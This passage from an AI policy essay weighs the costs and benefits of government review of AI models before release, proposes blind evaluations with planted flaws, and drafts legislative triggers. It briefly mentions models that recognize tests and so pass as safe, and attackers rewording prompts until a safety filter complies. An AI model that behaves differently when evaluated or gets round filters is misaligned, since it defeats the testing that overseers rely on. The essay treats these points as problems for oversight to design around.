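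*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a statistical reminder for doctors, describes the bound as the worst case compatible with the data, so it is not an estimate of the risk. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* that relying on such bounds to be cautious can backfire, and they recommend using what people already know about the risk.

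A clean record may not bring the two sides together. A pessimist might start with an estimated 10 percent chance of catastrophe per release, held about as firmly as if it came from ten earlier releases. After 60 safe releases, the standard Bayesian calculation lowers that estimate to 1.4 percent. For an optimist who starts at 0.1 percent, held as firmly as if it came from a thousand releases, the same record lowers the estimate only to 0.094 percent. The two estimates still differ by a factor of 15.

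The assumptions behind the bound also make the record seem more reassuring than it is. New models are more capable than old ones, so years of safe releases are mostly evidence about weaker models. Releases aren't independent either, because companies use similar safeguards and one method might defeat several of them. And a count of releases leaves out accidents during training and testing.

A clean record would not prove that a government approval system works either. A single catastrophe would not settle the dispute, because one in 60 releases would be compatible with a true risk of anywhere from about 0.04 to 9 percent per release, and investigators would still have to determine whether a government reviewer would have caught the problem. Near misses, such as the break-ins of 2026, are more useful evidence because they happen often enough to measure their rate.

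### When a review is worth its cost

A simple inequality shows which facts matter. Reviewing a model before release is worth the delay if

q(g − d)H > cT

Here *q* is the chance that the model has a serious hazard. The chance that someone catches the hazard and stops the release is *d* without a government review and *g* with one. *H* is the harm if nobody stops the release, *c* is the loss from each month of delay, and *T* is the number of months that the review adds.

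The following numbers are invented to show how the calculation works. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that one model in a thousand has a hazard that would cause $1 trillion in harm. Suppose also that developers would stop 60 percent of such models themselves, and that a review would raise that to 80 percent. The review would then prevent $200 million of expected harm per model. If it adds two months and each month costs $100 million, the delay would also cost $200 million. The table changes one assumption at a time.

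| Change | Expected harm prevented | Cost of delay | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200 million | $200 million | Breaks even |
| One model in 100 has a hazard | $2 billion | $200 million | Yes |
| One model in 10,000 has a hazard | $20 million | $200 million | No |
| Harm is $100 billion | $20 million | $200 million | No |
| With review, 62 percent are stopped | $20 million | $200 million | No |
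| With review, all are stopped | $400 million | $200 million | Yes |
| Review adds half a month | $200 million | $50 million | Yes |
| Review adds six months | $200 million | $600 million | No |

People's answers usually depend on how likely and how large they think a catastrophe would be, because those estimates differ by factors of ten or a hundred. On these assumptions, someone who thinks one model in a hundred is dangerous should accept a review of up to 20 months, while someone who thinks one in ten thousand is dangerous should accept a review of up to about six days.

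But if government reviewers catch nothing that developers miss, *g* equals *d* and the review is worthless no matter how large the danger is. Someone very worried about catastrophe could therefore reasonably oppose review by an incompetent agency. Review could even do harm if developers tested less carefully because they expected officials to find problems. The difference between *g* and *d* is much easier to measure in the next few years than the chance of a catastrophe.

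The government can partly control how much its review delays a launch. Delaney and colleagues report that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launching it, though that period has usually been shorter for newer models. A review conducted during internal use adds no delay unless it outlasts that period.

The inequality so far ignores safe models that officials wrongly refuse. If *r* is the additional chance that a review keeps a safe model off the market and *B* is the value lost when it does, the condition becomes

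q(g − d)H > cT + (1 − q)rB

Suppose a wrongful refusal costs $10 billion. If reviewers wrongly refuse 1 percent of safe models, that adds about $100 million to the cost of each review. In the starting example, the review would then have to stop an extra 30 percent of the dangerous models to break even, rather than 20 percent. If reviewers wrongly refuse 5 percent, the review would have to stop an extra 70 percent, which is impossible when developers already stop 60 percent themselves.

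A small rate of wrongful refusals can therefore defeat the case for reviewing every model. However, $10 billion would be far too high an estimate of the loss if the company could usually fix the model and apply again, because the refusal would then only add some delay.

### Studies that could measure the difference

In a blind parallel evaluation, a developer and a government team would test the same fixed version of a model with the same access. Before seeing each other's answers, both would record their findings and say whether they would release the model. The organizers should include models that the developer considers safe, because existing comparisons mostly involve models that developers had already called dangerous.

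The organizers could also plant known flaws, such as a disabled filter or a password-locked ability. The share of flaws that the developer misses and the government team catches would be an estimate of *g* − *d*, provided that officials would stop those releases.

This would take a fairly large study. If the government team caught four out of 20 planted flaws that the developer had missed, the estimate would be 20 percentage points, but the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 6 to 44. With 16 out of 80, the interval would narrow to about 12 to 30. If the review needed 20 points to be worthwhile, that still might not show whether it was.

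A developer that knows it is in a study may test more carefully than usual. The organizers could reduce this problem by choosing models at random after the developer has recorded its results. Planted flaws might also be easier to find than real ones. If a model can recognize tests, both teams could wrongly judge it safe, so their agreement would not prove that it is.

Access to models is a practical obstacle. According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), officials wanted to secure American systems before the companies shared their models with partners. Private evaluators may be able to start sooner, since CyberScoop reports that Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models.

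In Illinois, audits begin a year after most of the law takes effect, so researchers could compare how often companies depart from their frameworks in 2027, before audits, and in 2028, after they begin. Auditors may find more departures because they look harder, even if companies behave no differently, so researchers should judge both years by the same public evidence and treat the audit findings separately.

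Companies also know the audits are coming. They might improve their practices in 2027, which would make the audits appear to have little effect, or they might make their promises vaguer to leave less to audit. The White House accord complicates the comparison further, because its signatories are due to hire outside auditors before 2027. All the largest developers will become subject to audits at about the same time, which leaves no similar group without them. A few companies that qualify later might provide a small comparison.

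Researchers can study the frameworks themselves without anyone's permission, and Zhu has published the collected versions with the coding rules and data. Companies weakened, removed or relocated 78 percent of the existing commitments they materially changed in revisions made before S.B. 53 took effect, and 72 percent in revisions made since. With only six revisions in each group, the small improvement could easily be chance. Google DeepMind went against the trend in its latest revision, strengthening ten commitments and weakening or removing six.

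To test whether competition causes the loosening, researchers could check whether companies weaken their commitments soon after a rival releases a stronger model. They would also need to distinguish these cases from changes made because an early promise proved impractical. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and its direction, which would make such studies much easier.

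Incident reports that companies never file are hard to count. California could take every serious incident that victims, journalists or security firms discover and check whether the developer had already reported it. If 15 out of 20 were on file before the deadline, the reporting rate would be about 75 percent. That estimate would probably be too high, because companies have more reason to report incidents that outsiders are likely to notice. The check should also include incidents outside S.B. 53's narrow definition, because otherwise a 100 percent reporting rate could just mean that the law requires very little.

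### Triggers written in advance

Legislators could agree now on what evidence would change the rules, before anyone knows which side it will favor. Companies' frameworks already contain similar promises, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls "if-then commitments". In 2025 several developers strengthened their safeguards because they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold. A law could work the same way, with stronger powers beginning or existing powers ending when a specified event occurs.

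Anthropic wrote in a June 2026 post, quoted in The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO*, that a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". The Fable 5 dispute shows why. Anthropic complained that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a method of bypassing safeguards, and proposed scoring such methods by how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many tasks they work for, how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how easy they are to discover. If officials and developers had already agreed to suspend a model only when a bypass gave attackers a new ability, they could have tested whether it did by giving weaker models the same task.

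A statute might include triggers like these:

- If outside testers find a listed dangerous capability that developers had ruled out in two models within a year, government testing before release becomes compulsory.
- If a company releases a model despite a written warning that proves correct, officials gain a power to block.
- If government reviewers fail to catch most of the planted flaws that developers miss, their power to delay releases lapses until they improve.

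The last trigger uses planted flaws because real dangers may be rare. Even an excellent agency could review 20 models without finding a dangerous one, so finding none would be a poor reason to abolish the agency. The first two triggers rely on outside testers because a developer could avoid a trigger based on its own results by testing less thoroughly.

Bommasani and colleagues observe that any useful threshold is a compromise between what matters and what people can measure. Deaths are easy to verify, but a rule triggered by deaths takes effect too late. "Serious loss of control" could give an earlier warning, but companies and officials would argue about whether it had happened.

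Levy and Perl suggest that an authority fix both the acceptable probability of failure and the conditions of use before anyone runs the test. The authority might, for example, allow the pathogen filter to miss 1 percent of dangerous requests. To support a claim that the filter meets that limit, a tester would need about 300 randomly chosen dangerous requests without a miss, by the 3/*n* rule. A filter that stopped only 97 percent would miss about nine of the 300.

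Random requests test a filter less well than a determined attacker would, though. Levy and Perl cite research in which small changes of wording made leading models switch between refusing and complying 5 to 20 percent of the time, and an attacker would keep trying until some wording worked. So the trigger should also specify how long skilled testers get to attack the filter and how many successful attacks are too many.

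Someone still has to decide whether a trigger has been met. A testing agency might be tempted to find evidence that expands its powers, while an evaluator paid by the company might be tempted to overlook such evidence. A court or an independent panel would have less at stake, but it could check the decision properly only if it had legal access to the unredacted test results.
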